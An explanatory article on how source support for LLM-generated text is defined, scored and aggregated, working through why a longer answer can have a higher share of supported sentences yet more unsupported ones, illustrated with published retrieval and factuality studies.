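# Answer length and source support in generated text: why a longer answer can be better supported overall yet contain more unsupported sentences

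## What it means for a generated sentence to be supported, and how support is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI search, often answer a question in several paragraphs, and some "deep research" tools write whole reports with citations. Many of these systems first retrieve documents and write from them. Others write from what the model learned in training, and an evaluator looks for evidence afterwards. To measure how much of a text is supported by sources, researchers split it into pieces, check each piece against the documents and combine the results. The way they combine the results matters when answers differ in length, because a longer answer can have a larger share of supported sentences than a shorter one and still contain more unsupported ones.

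*Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a fairly typical experiment. The researchers took 100 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", collected paragraph-length answers from three models, and had annotators label each of 3,857 answer sentences as supported, partially supported or not supported by a set of documents. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was given relevant documents, 85% of its sentences were supported, 4% were partially supported and 11% were unsupported. When it answered without documents, 22% of its sentences were supported by the same set. Alpaca, a small open model, had 61% of its sentences supported when given the documents. The models are old, but the method is still used. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) applies the same kind of sentence-level check to the cited reports of research agents.

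### Attributable to Identified Sources

The usual definition of support comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a sentence Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) when it meets four conditions:

1. The system supplies, along with the sentence, some identified part P of a body of documents.
2. A reader can interpret the sentence in its context.
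3. The sentence, with its context spelled out, makes a statement that stands on its own (a question does not qualify).
4. A "generic hearer" would affirm "According to P, s", where s is that spelled-out statement.

Their running example is a conversation about George Harrison. A user asks what his first solo album was, learns that it was "Wonderwall Music", and asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies that he was 25 years old. This reply can't be checked on its own, since "he" could be anyone. In context it means that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out, and evaluators check this fuller paraphrase, which linguists call an explicature, against the source. The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't state his age, but evaluators can easily work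 it out from the two dates, so the sentence counts as supported.

Support therefore allows some inference, but how much is less clear. Rashkin and colleagues also consider a source that lists the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a sentence that says the full "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. To accept the sentence, a rater has to add the times, know which films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three times are for the theatrical editions, which not all raters will do.

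The raters work in two stages. They first see the output without the source and say whether they can interpret it. The source is hidden so that they can't use it to work out what a vague sentence means. They then see the source and say whether it supports all of the information in the output. A slightly altered detail or a missing piece of context is enough for a "no". Across four datasets, pairs of raters agreed on this second question 88% to 92% of the time.

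The two stages also affect the denominator, because only interpretable answers are scored for attribution. In one test, a small model that never saw the relevant document gave interpretable answers 57.8% of the time, and 25.2% of those answers were attributable. Just under 15% of all its answers were therefore both interpretable and attributable.

### Support and truth

The definition deliberately leaves out whether the source is reliable. As Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) write in *RARR*, "attribution does not entail correctness". A supported sentence can be false because its source is wrong, and a true sentence can be unsupported.

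A supported sentence can be false. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, describes how the podcast host Thomas Germain published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, with himself in first place. A day later, Google's AI summary ranked him first among tech journalists who eat hot dogs competitively and cited his win. The post supports the sentence "According to Germain's post, he won," even though the championship never took place.

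A true sentence can also lack support. Chen and colleagues used a question about how money travels from a buyer's pocket through the stock market to a company. The documents explained what shares are and what rights they carry. The answer added that people can buy shares through a broker or an online platform. This is true, but the documents never mention where to buy shares, so the sentence counts as unsupported. The researchers classify it as "hallucinated facts".

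A statement that one source does not support may be supported by another, and how often this happens depends on the source and the subject. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, took 30 statements that ChatGPT had written about little-known people, none of them supported by Wikipedia, and searched the wider web for support. They found it for three. The sample is small, but it suggests that gaps in Wikipedia explain only a minority of the failures, at least in biographies.

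A support figure is also hard to interpret without knowing which documents the answer was checked against. Chen and colleagues used an automatic checker to compare the same GPT-3.5 answers with several sets of documents. The checker found that 73.5% of the sentences were supported by the documents the model had used to write the answers, 31.4% by documents people had gathered for the same questions, and 3.9% by documents for unrelated questions.

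### Whole answers, sentences and atomic claims

Rashkin and colleagues asked raters to judge the whole output because two passages can each follow from a source but mislead when combined, for instance when a summary puts events in the wrong order. Gao and colleagues instead scored single sentences and reported the share that the evidence fully supports. Min and colleagues used a still smaller unit, the "atomic fact", which is a short statement containing one piece of information. "Atomic claim" is a safer name because some of these statements are false. They counted an average of 4.4 such claims per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

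Their data includes a generated biography of Ylona Garcia, in which one sentence says that she has appeared in TV shows and names three. The annotators checked this sentence against Wikipedia and split it as follows.

| Atomic claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has acted or appeared in several TV shows | Supported |
| Garcia appeared in *ASAP* | Supported |
| The letters ASAP mean All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party | Supported |
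| *ASAP* is a TV show | Supported |
| Garcia appeared in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents* is a TV show | Irrelevant |
| Garcia appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| There is a TV show called *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Irrelevant |

The two irrelevant claims matter only if Garcia was in those shows, which Wikipedia does not confirm. The sentence gets 0 out of 1 when scored as a whole and 4 out of 8 when scored by claim, or 4 out of 6 if the evaluator drops the irrelevant claims. Min and colleagues include irrelevant claims in the denominator of their published scores.

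Scoring claim by claim gives more detail, but a text has no single correct number of claims. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares how different tools split a sentence that gives France's population as 64.5 million, as of 2026 and excluding the overseas departments. RefChecker produces three claims, for the number, the year and the exclusion, while VeriScore keeps everything in one claim. If only the year is wrong, RefChecker's output scores 2 out of 3 and VeriScore's scores 0 out of 1.

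Splitting a sentence into smaller claims can remove details needed to check them. If the claim that France has 64.5 million people loses its date and territory, a checker may compare it with a figure for another year or area. Liu and colleagues keep such qualifiers attached for checking but count each one separately in the score. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, with their main judge model, this method had an average error of 0.082 against human scores, compared with 0.085 for RefChecker and 0.090 for VeriScore. On whole biographies, then, the choice of splitter seems to matter much less than the France example suggests.

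### Automatic scoring

Human checking is slow and expensive, so most evaluations now use a model instead. The procedure is to split the answer into sentences or claims, match each one to evidence, and decide whether the evidence supports it.

AutoAIS, the automatic version of AIS from Gao and colleagues, decides with an entailment model. This is a classifier that learns from pairs of texts, where people have marked whether the first implies the second. The procedure splits an answer y into sentences and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, which is roughly the explicature step done by machine. It then pairs every sentence s with every evidence snippet e in the set A. The entailment model gives each pair a probability, NLI(e, s), that e implies s. The score keeps the best snippet for each sentence and averages over sentences:

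AutoAIS(y, A) = average over s in y of [ maximum over e in A of NLI(e, s) ]

Suppose an answer has two sentences and the evidence two snippets. The first sentence gets support probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the second 0.2 and 0.3. The score is the average of the maxima, 0.9 and 0.3, which is 0.6. This is not the share of sentences that are supported. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, count a probability of 0.5 or more as support, which here would give one supported sentence out of two. Taking the maximum can also fail a sentence that needs two snippets together, because the model is given only one at a time.

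More recent evaluations tend to leave the decision to a general language model with written instructions, called a "judge". *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) uses the example of a deliberately wrong claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, with a citation to an online calculus textbook. The pipeline first extracts the claim and its citation. The judge then checks whether the page is relevant, which it is because the book covers Taylor series. Finally, the judge checks whether the page supports the claim. The claim fails because the book defines the series as an infinite sum.

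Pipelines also differ in how they split the text. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) uses a language model to extract the claims and check each against the citations next to it. *Cited but Not Verified* uses an ordinary parser to extract pairs of claim and citation, so a sentence without a citation forms no pair. Evaluators can also use such pairs to report citation precision and citation recall, which score the citations along with the text. Automatic judges make mistakes, and *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) documents how they disagree with one another. They can still be good enough for comparing whole systems. Bohnet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between AutoAIS and human ratings across systems, but a much weaker one on single answers.

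### Four ways to add up the results

Once every sentence has a verdict, there are at least four reasonable ways to summarise a set of answers. The pooled support rate is the number of supported sentences divided by the number of all sentences, across all answers. The average support rate per answer is the mean of each answer's own share of supported sentences. The share of fully supported answers is the fraction of answers in which every sentence is supported. The unsupported count is the number of unsupported sentences. All four treat a partially supported sentence as unsupported, because the source has to back its whole content.

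Take three answers of very different lengths.

| Answer | Sentences | Supported | Support rate | Fully supported? | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 100% | Yes | 0 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 80% | No | 1 |
| C | 20 | 12 | 60% | No | 8 |
| All three | 27 | 18 | Pooled 66.7%, average 80% | 1 in 3 | 9 |

The pooled rate is 18/27, or 66.7%. The average per answer is (100 + 80 + 60)/3, or 80%. Nobody has made an error; the two figures weight the answers differently. The pooled rate is itself a weighted average in which each answer counts in proportion to its length:

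(2/27 × 100%) + (5/27 × 80%) + (20/27 × 60%) = 66.7%

Answer C holds 20 of the 27 sentences, so it carries 74% of the weight in the pooled rate. Removing C raises that rate to 6/7, or 85.7%, while removing A lowers it only to 16/25, or 64%. The average per answer gives A and C equal weight, so it rises to 90% without C and falls to 70% without A. However, it gives more weight to a sentence in a short answer. Each of A's two sentences makes up a sixth of the average and each of C's twenty a sixtieth, a tenfold difference, whereas the pooled rate weights every sentence equally.

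The right figure depends on the question. The pooled rate gives the chance that a sentence picked at random from everything the system wrote is supported. The average of the per-answer rates gives that chance when an answer is picked at random first, then a sentence within it. A reader who intends to rely on an entire answer probably cares most about the share of answers that are fully supported, while an editor who has to fix every unsupported sentence cares about how many there are.

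Published work uses all of these, but does not always label them clearly. Chen and colleagues report percentages pooled over sentences. Min and colleagues define their score as an average per answer and leave out prompts that the model declined to answer. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the same score, describes it as supported facts divided by all the facts a model generated, which, read literally, is the pooled rate. On the toy set, the two definitions would give scores 13 points apart.

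Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, which Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, scores support strictly. Models respond to requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), and a response counts as accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. Short, evasive answers would do well under this rule. In one of the paper's examples, the response to a request for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy calls it renewable and clean, with "some challenges too". The document supports all of that, but the response is nearly useless, and the benchmark disqualifies responses of this kind.

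The gap between these figures can be large in real data. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports a test of Google's AI search summaries on 1,609 factual questions, in which the startup Oumi checked support with its own judge model. The cited pages supported 67% of the 4,876 claims, but only 39% of the summaries were both correct and fully supported. Even if all 137 incorrect summaries had been fully supported, the share of fully supported summaries would have been only 48%. About 1,600 claims were unsupported, or roughly one per summary, and the summaries averaged only three claims each.

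## How the share of supported sentences and the number of unsupported ones can rise together

An answer can have a higher support rate than another and still contain more unsupported sentences. This didn't happen in the example with answers A, B and C, where the longest answer had the lowest support rate and the most unsupported sentences. But suppose one system answers a question in 5 sentences, 80% of them supported, and another answers it in 20 sentences, 90% of them supported. The short answer contains one unsupported sentence and the long answer contains two.

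### The condition

Let the shorter answer have n1 sentences and a support rate of p1, and the longer answer n2 sentences and a support rate of p2. They contain n1(1 − p1) and n2(1 − p2) unsupported sentences, respectively.

The longer answer has the higher support rate when p2 > p1. This is the same as saying that its unsupported share is smaller, 1 − p2 < 1 − p1. Dividing by 1 − p2 gives

(1 − p1)/(1 − p2) > 1

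The longer answer has more unsupported sentences when n2(1 − p2) > n1(1 − p1). Dividing by n1(1 − p2) gives

(1 − p1)/(1 − p2) < n2/n1

Both things are therefore true exactly when

1 < (1 − p1)/(1 − p2) < n2/n1

The middle term is the factor by which the longer answer cuts the unsupported share, and n2/n1 is the factor by which it is longer. In the example, the unsupported share halves, from 20% to 10%, while the length quadruples. The division requires p2 to be below 1. If p2 equals 1, the longer answer has no unsupported sentences, so their number can't have risen.

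In the next table, the short answer always has 5 sentences, of which 80% are supported and one is unsupported, while the support rate of the 20-sentence answer varies.

| Support rate of the long answer | Its unsupported sentences | (1 − p1)/(1 − p2) | Compared with the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5 | 0.8 | Lower rate, more unsupported |
| 80% | 4 | 1 | Same rate, more unsupported |
| 90% | 2 | 2 | Higher rate, more unsupported |
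| 95% | 1 | 4 | Higher rate, same number |
| 100% | 0 | – | Higher rate, fewer unsupported |

The long answer has both a higher share of supported sentences and more unsupported ones when its share is between 80% and 95%. In general, this happens when the long answer's share, p2, is between the short answer's share, p1, and 1 − (n1/n2)(1 − p1), where n1 and n2 are the numbers of sentences in the short and long answers. If the short answer's share were 96%, the range would narrow to 96% to 99%, which would still include an improvement to 98%. For answers of equal length the range is empty, because a higher share of supported sentences always means fewer unsupported ones.

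The condition also applies to sets of answers if n1 and n2 are average lengths and p1 and p2 are pooled support rates. Averaging the support rates of individual answers can give the wrong number of unsupported sentences. For answers A, B and C, that average was 80%, which would imply 5.4 unsupported sentences out of 27, but there were 9.

### The support rate of the added text

A longer answer sometimes consists of the shorter one plus some new sentences. In that case it is natural to ask how well the new sentences are supported. This is the marginal support rate:

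m = (n2p2 − n1p1)/(n2 − n1)

In the example, the long answer has 18 supported sentences and the short one has 4, so m is 14/15, or 93%.

The overall rate p2 is a weighted average of p1 and m, so it exceeds p1 whenever m does. The unsupported count grows by (n2 − n1)(1 − m), so it rises whenever m is below 1. The condition above is therefore p1 < m < 1. This seems fairly easy to meet, since the new text has to be better supported than the old text but not perfectly supported, and even one unsupported sentence among fifteen new ones raises the count.

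The marginal rate, which is the share of added sentences that are supported, can also show that additions are weak when the overall rate barely changes. If an answer grows from 20 sentences with 95% supported to 25 sentences with 92% supported, the overall rate drops by only three percentage points, but the marginal rate is 80% because one of the five new sentences is unsupported.

Most experiments compare answers that a model wrote separately. In that case, m is best treated as a summary of the difference between the answers, because it does not describe any actual stretch of text. It can even exceed 100% if the long answer has fewer unsupported sentences than the short one. Going from 5 sentences at 80% support to 20 at 100% adds 16 supported sentences and removes one unsupported sentence, for a net gain of 15 sentences, so m is 16/15, or 107%.

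Adding text to an answer lowers its support rate only if the new text is worse supported than the rest. If it is equally well supported, the rate stays the same and only the number of unsupported sentences grows. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compares concise and verbose answers using the faithfulness score from RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit. The score is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. On SQuAD v2, a set of questions with short answers, length and faithfulness had a correlation of −0.56. On two other question sets the correlations were about −0.25, and neither was statistically significant. The paper attributes the advantage of concise answers to their having fewer claims for the judge to flag. That would explain a lower count of flagged claims, but not a higher share of supported ones. The paper's other explanation for SQuAD, that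 verbose answers pick up "more unsupported elaboration", fits the result better.

### The chance that a whole answer is supported

Some readers need every sentence to be supported. If each sentence has a chance p of being supported, independently of the others, the chance that all n are supported is p to the power n. In the example, that chance is 0.8^5, or 33%, for the short answer and 0.9^20, or 12%, for the long one. To match the short answer, the long one would need p to be about 94.6%.

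That is close to the 95% at which the two answers have equally many unsupported sentences, because when p is near 1, p^n is approximately e^(−n(1−p)), where n(1 − p) is the expected number of unsupported sentences. Under independence, the share of fully supported answers therefore depends almost entirely on that number rather than on the rate itself.

*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on reducing errors in industrial uses of language models, gives both formulas: p^n for the probability that an output of n items has no errors, and n(1 − p) for the expected number of errors. It also warns that language models break the independence assumption, since misreading a constraint early on tends to make everything that depends on it wrong. This dependence doesn't change the expected number of errors, but it can greatly change the share of answers that are fully supported.

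A hundred 20-sentence answers with a pooled support rate of 90% contain 200 unsupported sentences. If these are distributed at random, about 12 of the answers will be fully supported. If they are all in ten answers, the other 90 will be fully supported. If every answer has exactly two, no answer will be fully supported.

A less extreme case is probably closer to real use. Suppose half of the questions are well documented, and 98% of the sentences in their answers are supported, compared with 82% for the other half. The average is still 90%, but the expected share of fully supported answers is now 34%, the mean of 0.98^20 and 0.82^20. This is slightly more than the 33% for the short answers, but unsupported sentences would presumably cluster in some of the short answers too. If the short answers' support rates were 96% and 64% for the two halves, 46% of them would be fully supported. The share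 of fully supported answers would still be lower for the long answers, by 12 percentage points instead of 21.

*Toward Epistemic Stability* adds that a cascade of errors can lower the chance of an error-free output below p^n. This seems mistaken if p is the average over all items, including those in the cascade, because a cascade adds errors only to outputs that already contain one and so doesn't change the share of error-free outputs.

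Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found that errors clustered in the answers of 16 small open models. They gave the models 600 questions that each asked for five facts about one topic, and measured whether the facts were correct, not whether a source supported them. The models got the fifth fact right 30% of the time overall, but 57% of the time when they had got the first four right. After a run of three errors, accuracy on the next fact fell from 45% to 24%. Some of this clustering must reflect the topics. Half of them came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, so four correct facts in a row are a sign that the model knows the topic.

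Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, checked the atomic claims in biographies by OpenAI's GPT-4o against Wikipedia and Google results, and marked each claim that neither supported. They then measured how the marks were correlated within each biography, after subtracting that biography's average to remove differences in difficulty between topics. The correlation was only about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. Errors within one answer therefore seem to be nearly independent once the difficulty of the topic is taken into account. Most of the clustering that matters for fully supported answers probably comes from some questions being harder than others, as in the example with 98% and 82%.

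Risk can also vary from sentence to sentence inside one answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes this argument about tokens instead of sentences. It holds that errors concentrate in a small number of key tokens, and replaces p^n with

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate and e_non is the much lower error rate of the others.

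Suppose a 20-sentence answer has 16 sentences that are certain to be supported and 4 that each have an even chance. The expected support rate is 90%, but the chance that every sentence is supported is 0.5^4, or about 6%. This is half the 12% that p^n gives if every sentence has a 90% chance of support. For a given average, the chance of full support is lower when risk varies between sentences in an answer, and higher when it varies between answers. Adding 20 more sentences that are certain to be supported raises the expected support rate to 95%, but the expected number of unsupported sentences stays at two and the chance of full support stays at 6%.

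### Plan-based retrieval

The share of supported sentences and the number of unsupported ones appear to have risen together in an experiment reported in *Analysis of Plan-based Retrieval for Grounded Text Generation* (Godbole, Monath and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wanted to reduce unsupported text by improving the web search that comes before the writing. They asked models to write short biographies and descriptions of events, using four sets of names.

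| Set | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki-Ent | People with Wikipedia pages, from the list that Min and colleagues used | 81 |
| Wiki-Event | Events with Wikipedia pages | 233 |
| Researcher | Organisers of academic conferences, most without a Wikipedia page | 106 |
| News Events | Events that began in August 2023, after the models' training data ended | 52 |

The main experiments used two Google models, text-bison-001 and the larger text-unicorn-001. In the simplest condition, the model wrote from memory. With single retrieval, the system searched the web for the name, put the snippets in the prompt, and instructed the model to use only facts from them. Doubled single retrieval used twice as many snippets from the same search.

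Plan-based retrieval takes more steps:

1. The system searches for the name, as before.
2. The model reads the results and outlines the text paragraph by paragraph. For the pharaoh Ramesses IV, one such outline begins with a paragraph on who he was and when he reigned, then has one on his father's assassination and one on his burial.
3. For each paragraph, the model writes the questions it would need answered.
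4. The system runs a second round of searches with these questions.
5. The model writes the final text.

The last step has two variants. In variant A, the model gets the new search results and the same writing instruction as in single retrieval. In variant B, a separate question-answering model first extracts an answer to each question, and the writing model works from the list of questions and answers. If the extractor has no confident answer, the question stays on the list with a note to skip it.

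Godbole and colleagues used AutoAIS to check whether any retrieved passage or extracted answer supported each sentence. They report the share of answers that are fully supported (strict), the average support rate per answer (macro) and the support rate for all sentences pooled together (micro). They also report length and ROUGE precision, which here is the share of an answer's words or word sequences that also occur in the retrieved material. The length column is labelled as tokens, but the text describes it as a number of words. This shouldn't matter much, since the condition uses only the ratio of two lengths. All figures are averages over three runs.

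These are the results for text-bison on Wiki-Ent. The overlap column is ROUGE precision for two-word sequences.

| Method | Pooled support | Average per answer | Fully supported | Overlap | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 16.3% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 97 |
| Single retrieval | 83.1% | 83.1% | 60.9% | 74.2% | 88 |
| Doubled single retrieval | 86.7% | 87.4% | 67.0% | 80.5% | 87 |
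| Plan-based, variant A | 94.2% | 95.2% | 84.8% | 93.0% | 93 |
| Plan-based, variant B | 90.7% | 90.4% | 63.4% | 89.5% | 134 |

Variant B has a higher support rate than doubled single retrieval, both pooled and averaged per answer, and it overlaps more with the retrieved text. But a smaller share of its answers are fully supported, 63.4% against 67.0%. Godbole and colleagues point out that length affects this last measure, because an answer with more sentences has more chances to include an unsupported one.

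Applying the condition requires assuming that both methods write sentences of the same average length, because the paper reports length in words, not sentences. The unsupported share falls from 13.3% to 9.3%, a factor of 1.43, while the length grows by a factor of 1.55. Since 1.43 lies between 1 and 1.55, variant B has both a higher support rate and more unsupported sentences, by about 8%. It also has about 62% more supported sentences, and the marginal support rate is 98%.

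The 8% increase in unsupported sentences would vanish if variant B's sentences were more than 8% longer on average. The fall in fully supported answers doesn't rely on an assumption about sentence length, but it is also small. It is about nine answers out of 243 (81 people, three runs each), which could easily be chance.

The results for the other three sets are somewhat reassuring. Where a cell in this table has two figures, the first is for doubled single retrieval and the second is for variant B, again with text-bison.

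| Set | Pooled support | Fully supported | Length | (1 − p1)/(1 − p2) | n2/n1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-Ent | 86.7%, 90.7% | 67.0%, 63.4% | 87, 134 | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Wiki-Event | 91.1%, 91.9% | 75.4%, 73.0% | 79, 114 | 1.09 | 1.45 |
| Researcher | 87.6%, 88.9% | 69.8%, 64.8% | 75, 98 | 1.12 | 1.31 |
| News Events | 87.6%, 91.5% | 61.5%, 66.7% | 80, 125 | 1.45 | 1.56 |

All four sets meet the condition. Wiki-Event meets it by the widest margin, with about a third more unsupported sentences. The share of fully supported answers falls on three sets and rises on News Events. On that set, variant B seems to have slightly more unsupported sentences, but in fewer answers. Clustering would produce this pattern, though a difference in sentence length could too.

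Whether the supported share and the number of unsupported sentences both rise depends on the baseline. Compared with ordinary single retrieval, variant B raises both only on Wiki-Event and, narrowly, on News Events. On Wiki-Ent, the unsupported share falls by a factor of 1.82 while the answers are only 1.53 times as long, so variant B has a higher supported share and fewer unsupported sentences.

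The support rates themselves may also be inflated, because plan-based retrieval collects more documents and so gives AutoAIS more chances to find a match for any given sentence. Godbole and colleagues tested this by rescoring text-unicorn's single-retrieval answers on News Events against the documents from both methods. The support rate rose from 88.2% to 90.5%, still well short of variant B's 96.0%, so extra documents can't explain the whole gap. But text-bison's gains over doubled retrieval on Wiki-Event and Researcher are only 0.8 and 1.4 points, and an effect of about two points would cancel them. The effect might be smaller here, since doubled retrieval starts with more documents. If it did cancel the gains, the longer answers on those two sets would have more unsupported sentences without a better support rate.

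The Wiki-Ent figures don't show how much the errors cluster. If the sentences average 20 words, p^n predicts that 54% of the doubled-retrieval answers and 52% of variant B's would be fully supported, well below the observed 67% and 63%. If they average 30 words, the predictions are 66% and 65%, close enough to the observed shares to suggest almost no clustering.

### What happens when the evidence stays the same

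Variants A and B come closer to isolating the effect of writing more, because they use the same search results. On all four sets with both Google models, B has longer answers than A, a lower pooled support rate, and a smaller share of fully supported answers. For text-bison on Wiki-Ent, the pooled rate is 94.2% for A and 90.7% for B, and the marginal support rate between them is 83%. If sentence lengths are equal, B has about 2.3 times as many unsupported sentences as A and 39% more supported ones.

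The same variant B answers are therefore better supported than those from doubled retrieval, but less well supported than variant A's. Better searching improves support in both variants, and B appears to lose part of the gain because its answers are longer. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, though, because variant B's model works from short extracted answers and might fill in details that the extractor dropped. Godbole and colleagues describe the choice of prompt as a trade-off between length and attribution, and note that it may depend on the model.

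To check whether the plan-based answers were also more useful, three annotators, two of whom wrote the paper, compared answers without knowing which method had produced them. They found the plan-based answer more informative in about 55% of pairs and the single-retrieval answer in about 18%. They judged informativeness by the number of distinct, relevant facts, regardless of whether the facts were true. A separate check found that variant A repeats itself no more than single retrieval does, which matters because repeating supported sentences is an easy way to raise a support rate. The published repetition figures don't cover the longer variant B.

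Some parts of the method make answers both longer and better supported. When the researchers removed the second round of searches from variant B, with text-bison on Wiki-Ent, the answers shrank from 134 words to 99. They report that the second round adds about five points to both the pooled rate and the average per answer, and about two points to the share of fully supported answers. On those approximate figures, the longer answers also have fewer unsupported sentences. They would have had more if the pooled rate had improved by less than about 3.4 points.

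The notes on unanswerable questions, by contrast, make answers shorter and better supported. Using text-unicorn, Godbole and colleagues compared the usual variant B with a version that silently dropped these questions from the list.

| Set | Unanswerable questions | Pooled support | Fully supported | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Marked "skip" | 93.8% | 81.8% | 105 |
| Researcher | Dropped | 93.0% | 79.3% | 108 |
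| News Events | Marked "skip" | 96.0% | 82.7% | 136 |
| News Events | Dropped | 93.5% | 76.9% | 147 |

On News Events, dropping the questions adds 11 words to the average answer, and the marginal support rate is 64%. On Researcher it is 70%, but that figure is uncertain because it comes from a difference of fewer than four words. A plausible explanation is that the model writes about the missing facts anyway unless the prompt includes an instruction to leave them out. The overall rates fall by only 0.8 and 2.5 points, so they barely reflect how poorly supported the extra text is.

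### Where the longer answers win on every measure

The larger model, text-unicorn, does much better with variant B. Its answers are longer on all four sets than with doubled single retrieval, and they have a higher pooled support rate and are more often fully supported.

| Set | Pooled support | Fully supported | Length | (1 − p1)/(1 − p2) | n2/n1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-Ent | 84.0%, 93.0% | 58.7%, 70.0% | 110, 164 | 2.30 | 1.49 |
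| Wiki-Event | 86.0%, 94.1% | 67.5%, 82.4% | 101, 115 | 2.39 | 1.14 |
| Researcher | 86.0%, 93.8% | 63.2%, 81.8% | 94, 105 | 2.26 | 1.12 |
| News Events | 85.8%, 96.0% | 63.5%, 82.7% | 104, 136 | 3.56 | 1.30 |

The unsupported share falls by more than half on every set, and length grows by at most half. Variant B therefore has 35% to 63% fewer unsupported sentences, if sentence lengths are equal. Part of the reason is that doubling the snippets didn't help this model. On Wiki-Ent, its pooled support rate was 87.4% with ordinary single retrieval and 84.0% with doubled snippets. Compared with ordinary single retrieval, variant B just meets the condition on that set, with factors of 1.81 and 1.88, although its share of fully supported answers is still higher.

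A smaller test on Wiki-Ent used an open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Variant B gave the shortest answers of the four retrieval methods, at 162 words compared with 170 for doubled retrieval. Its pooled support rate was slightly higher than that of doubled retrieval (77.1% against 76.6%), and more of its answers were fully supported (25.0% against 20.3%). Because its answers were shorter and better supported, they also contained fewer unsupported sentences.

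The text-bison results therefore don't generalise to all plan-based retrieval. A better support rate comes with more unsupported sentences only when the answers lengthen enough to outweigh the improvement, and whether they did varied with the model and the baseline.

### A similar pattern in factual errors

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains figures that follow the same pattern, though they measure factual errors rather than source support. OpenAI ran four models, with web browsing enabled, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access then looked for minor and major errors. The chart gives three numbers for each model.

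| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

o3 has a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o, but more of its answers contain a major error. If the shares are pooled, o3 made about 8.8 claims per answer, 1.1 of them incorrect, and GPT-4o about 7.8, with 1.0 incorrect. The share of incorrect claims falls by a factor of 1.02 and the number of claims grows by a factor of 1.13, so the condition holds.

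The first gap, however, is only 0.2 points, which is too small to support a firm conclusion. Human reviewers agreed with the grader on 75% of claims, although OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader was usually right. It is safer to say that the two models had about the same share of incorrect claims and that o3 made more claims. The figures for whole answers also count only major errors, while the figures for claims include minor ones, so a difference in severity could contribute. OpenAI reported a similar pattern when it compared o3 with the earlier o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. It wrote that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and so produces more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones.

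Newer models have superseded all of these, and OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Even in the 2025 chart, models that made more claims did not always make more errors. By the same calculation, gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per answer and gpt-5-main about 6.5, but gpt-5-thinking made about half as many incorrect claims (0.34 per answer against 0.63).

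## Why support often falls as an answer is made longer

The comparisons so far were between different models or search methods, so length was never the only thing that changed. Zhao and colleagues tested length separately by giving GPT-4o the same requests and changing only the number of words asked for. The share of claims they could confirm fell by one to four percentage points as the answers grew from about 100 to 500 words.

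### GPT-4o at five lengths

The study used the names of 183 people, some famous and some obscure, and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. Each prompt was "Tell me a bio of" or "Tell me about", followed by the name, with an instruction to write around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Because the model had no documents to write from, the study measures factual precision, the share of atomic claims that outside evidence confirms, rather than support by a source the model was given.

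The checking works in two levels:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims.
2. Another model compares each claim with a Wikipedia page.
3. If the page doesn't support a claim, the checker rewrites the claim so that it makes sense alone, runs one Google search, and compares it with the titles and snippets of the top five results.

A claim counts as an error only if it fails both times. The web search helps because a person's Wikipedia page leaves a lot out. The page on the actor Lanny Flaherty, for instance, doesn't list the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but the film's page does.

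Three annotators with full internet access checked 786 claims, and the automatic checker agreed with their majority verdict 89.3% of the time. Agreement was 70.0% for the Wikipedia-only method of Min and colleagues and 84.5% for SAFE, an earlier checker that runs five searches per claim.

An 11% disagreement rate is still larger than the share of GPT-4o's claims that the checker marked as errors at any reported biography length, so the absolute figures are uncertain. The trend is more reliable if the checker errs at the same rate at every length. It might not, because longer biographies probably include more obscure details, and one page and five snippets are less likely to confirm an obscure detail even when it is true.

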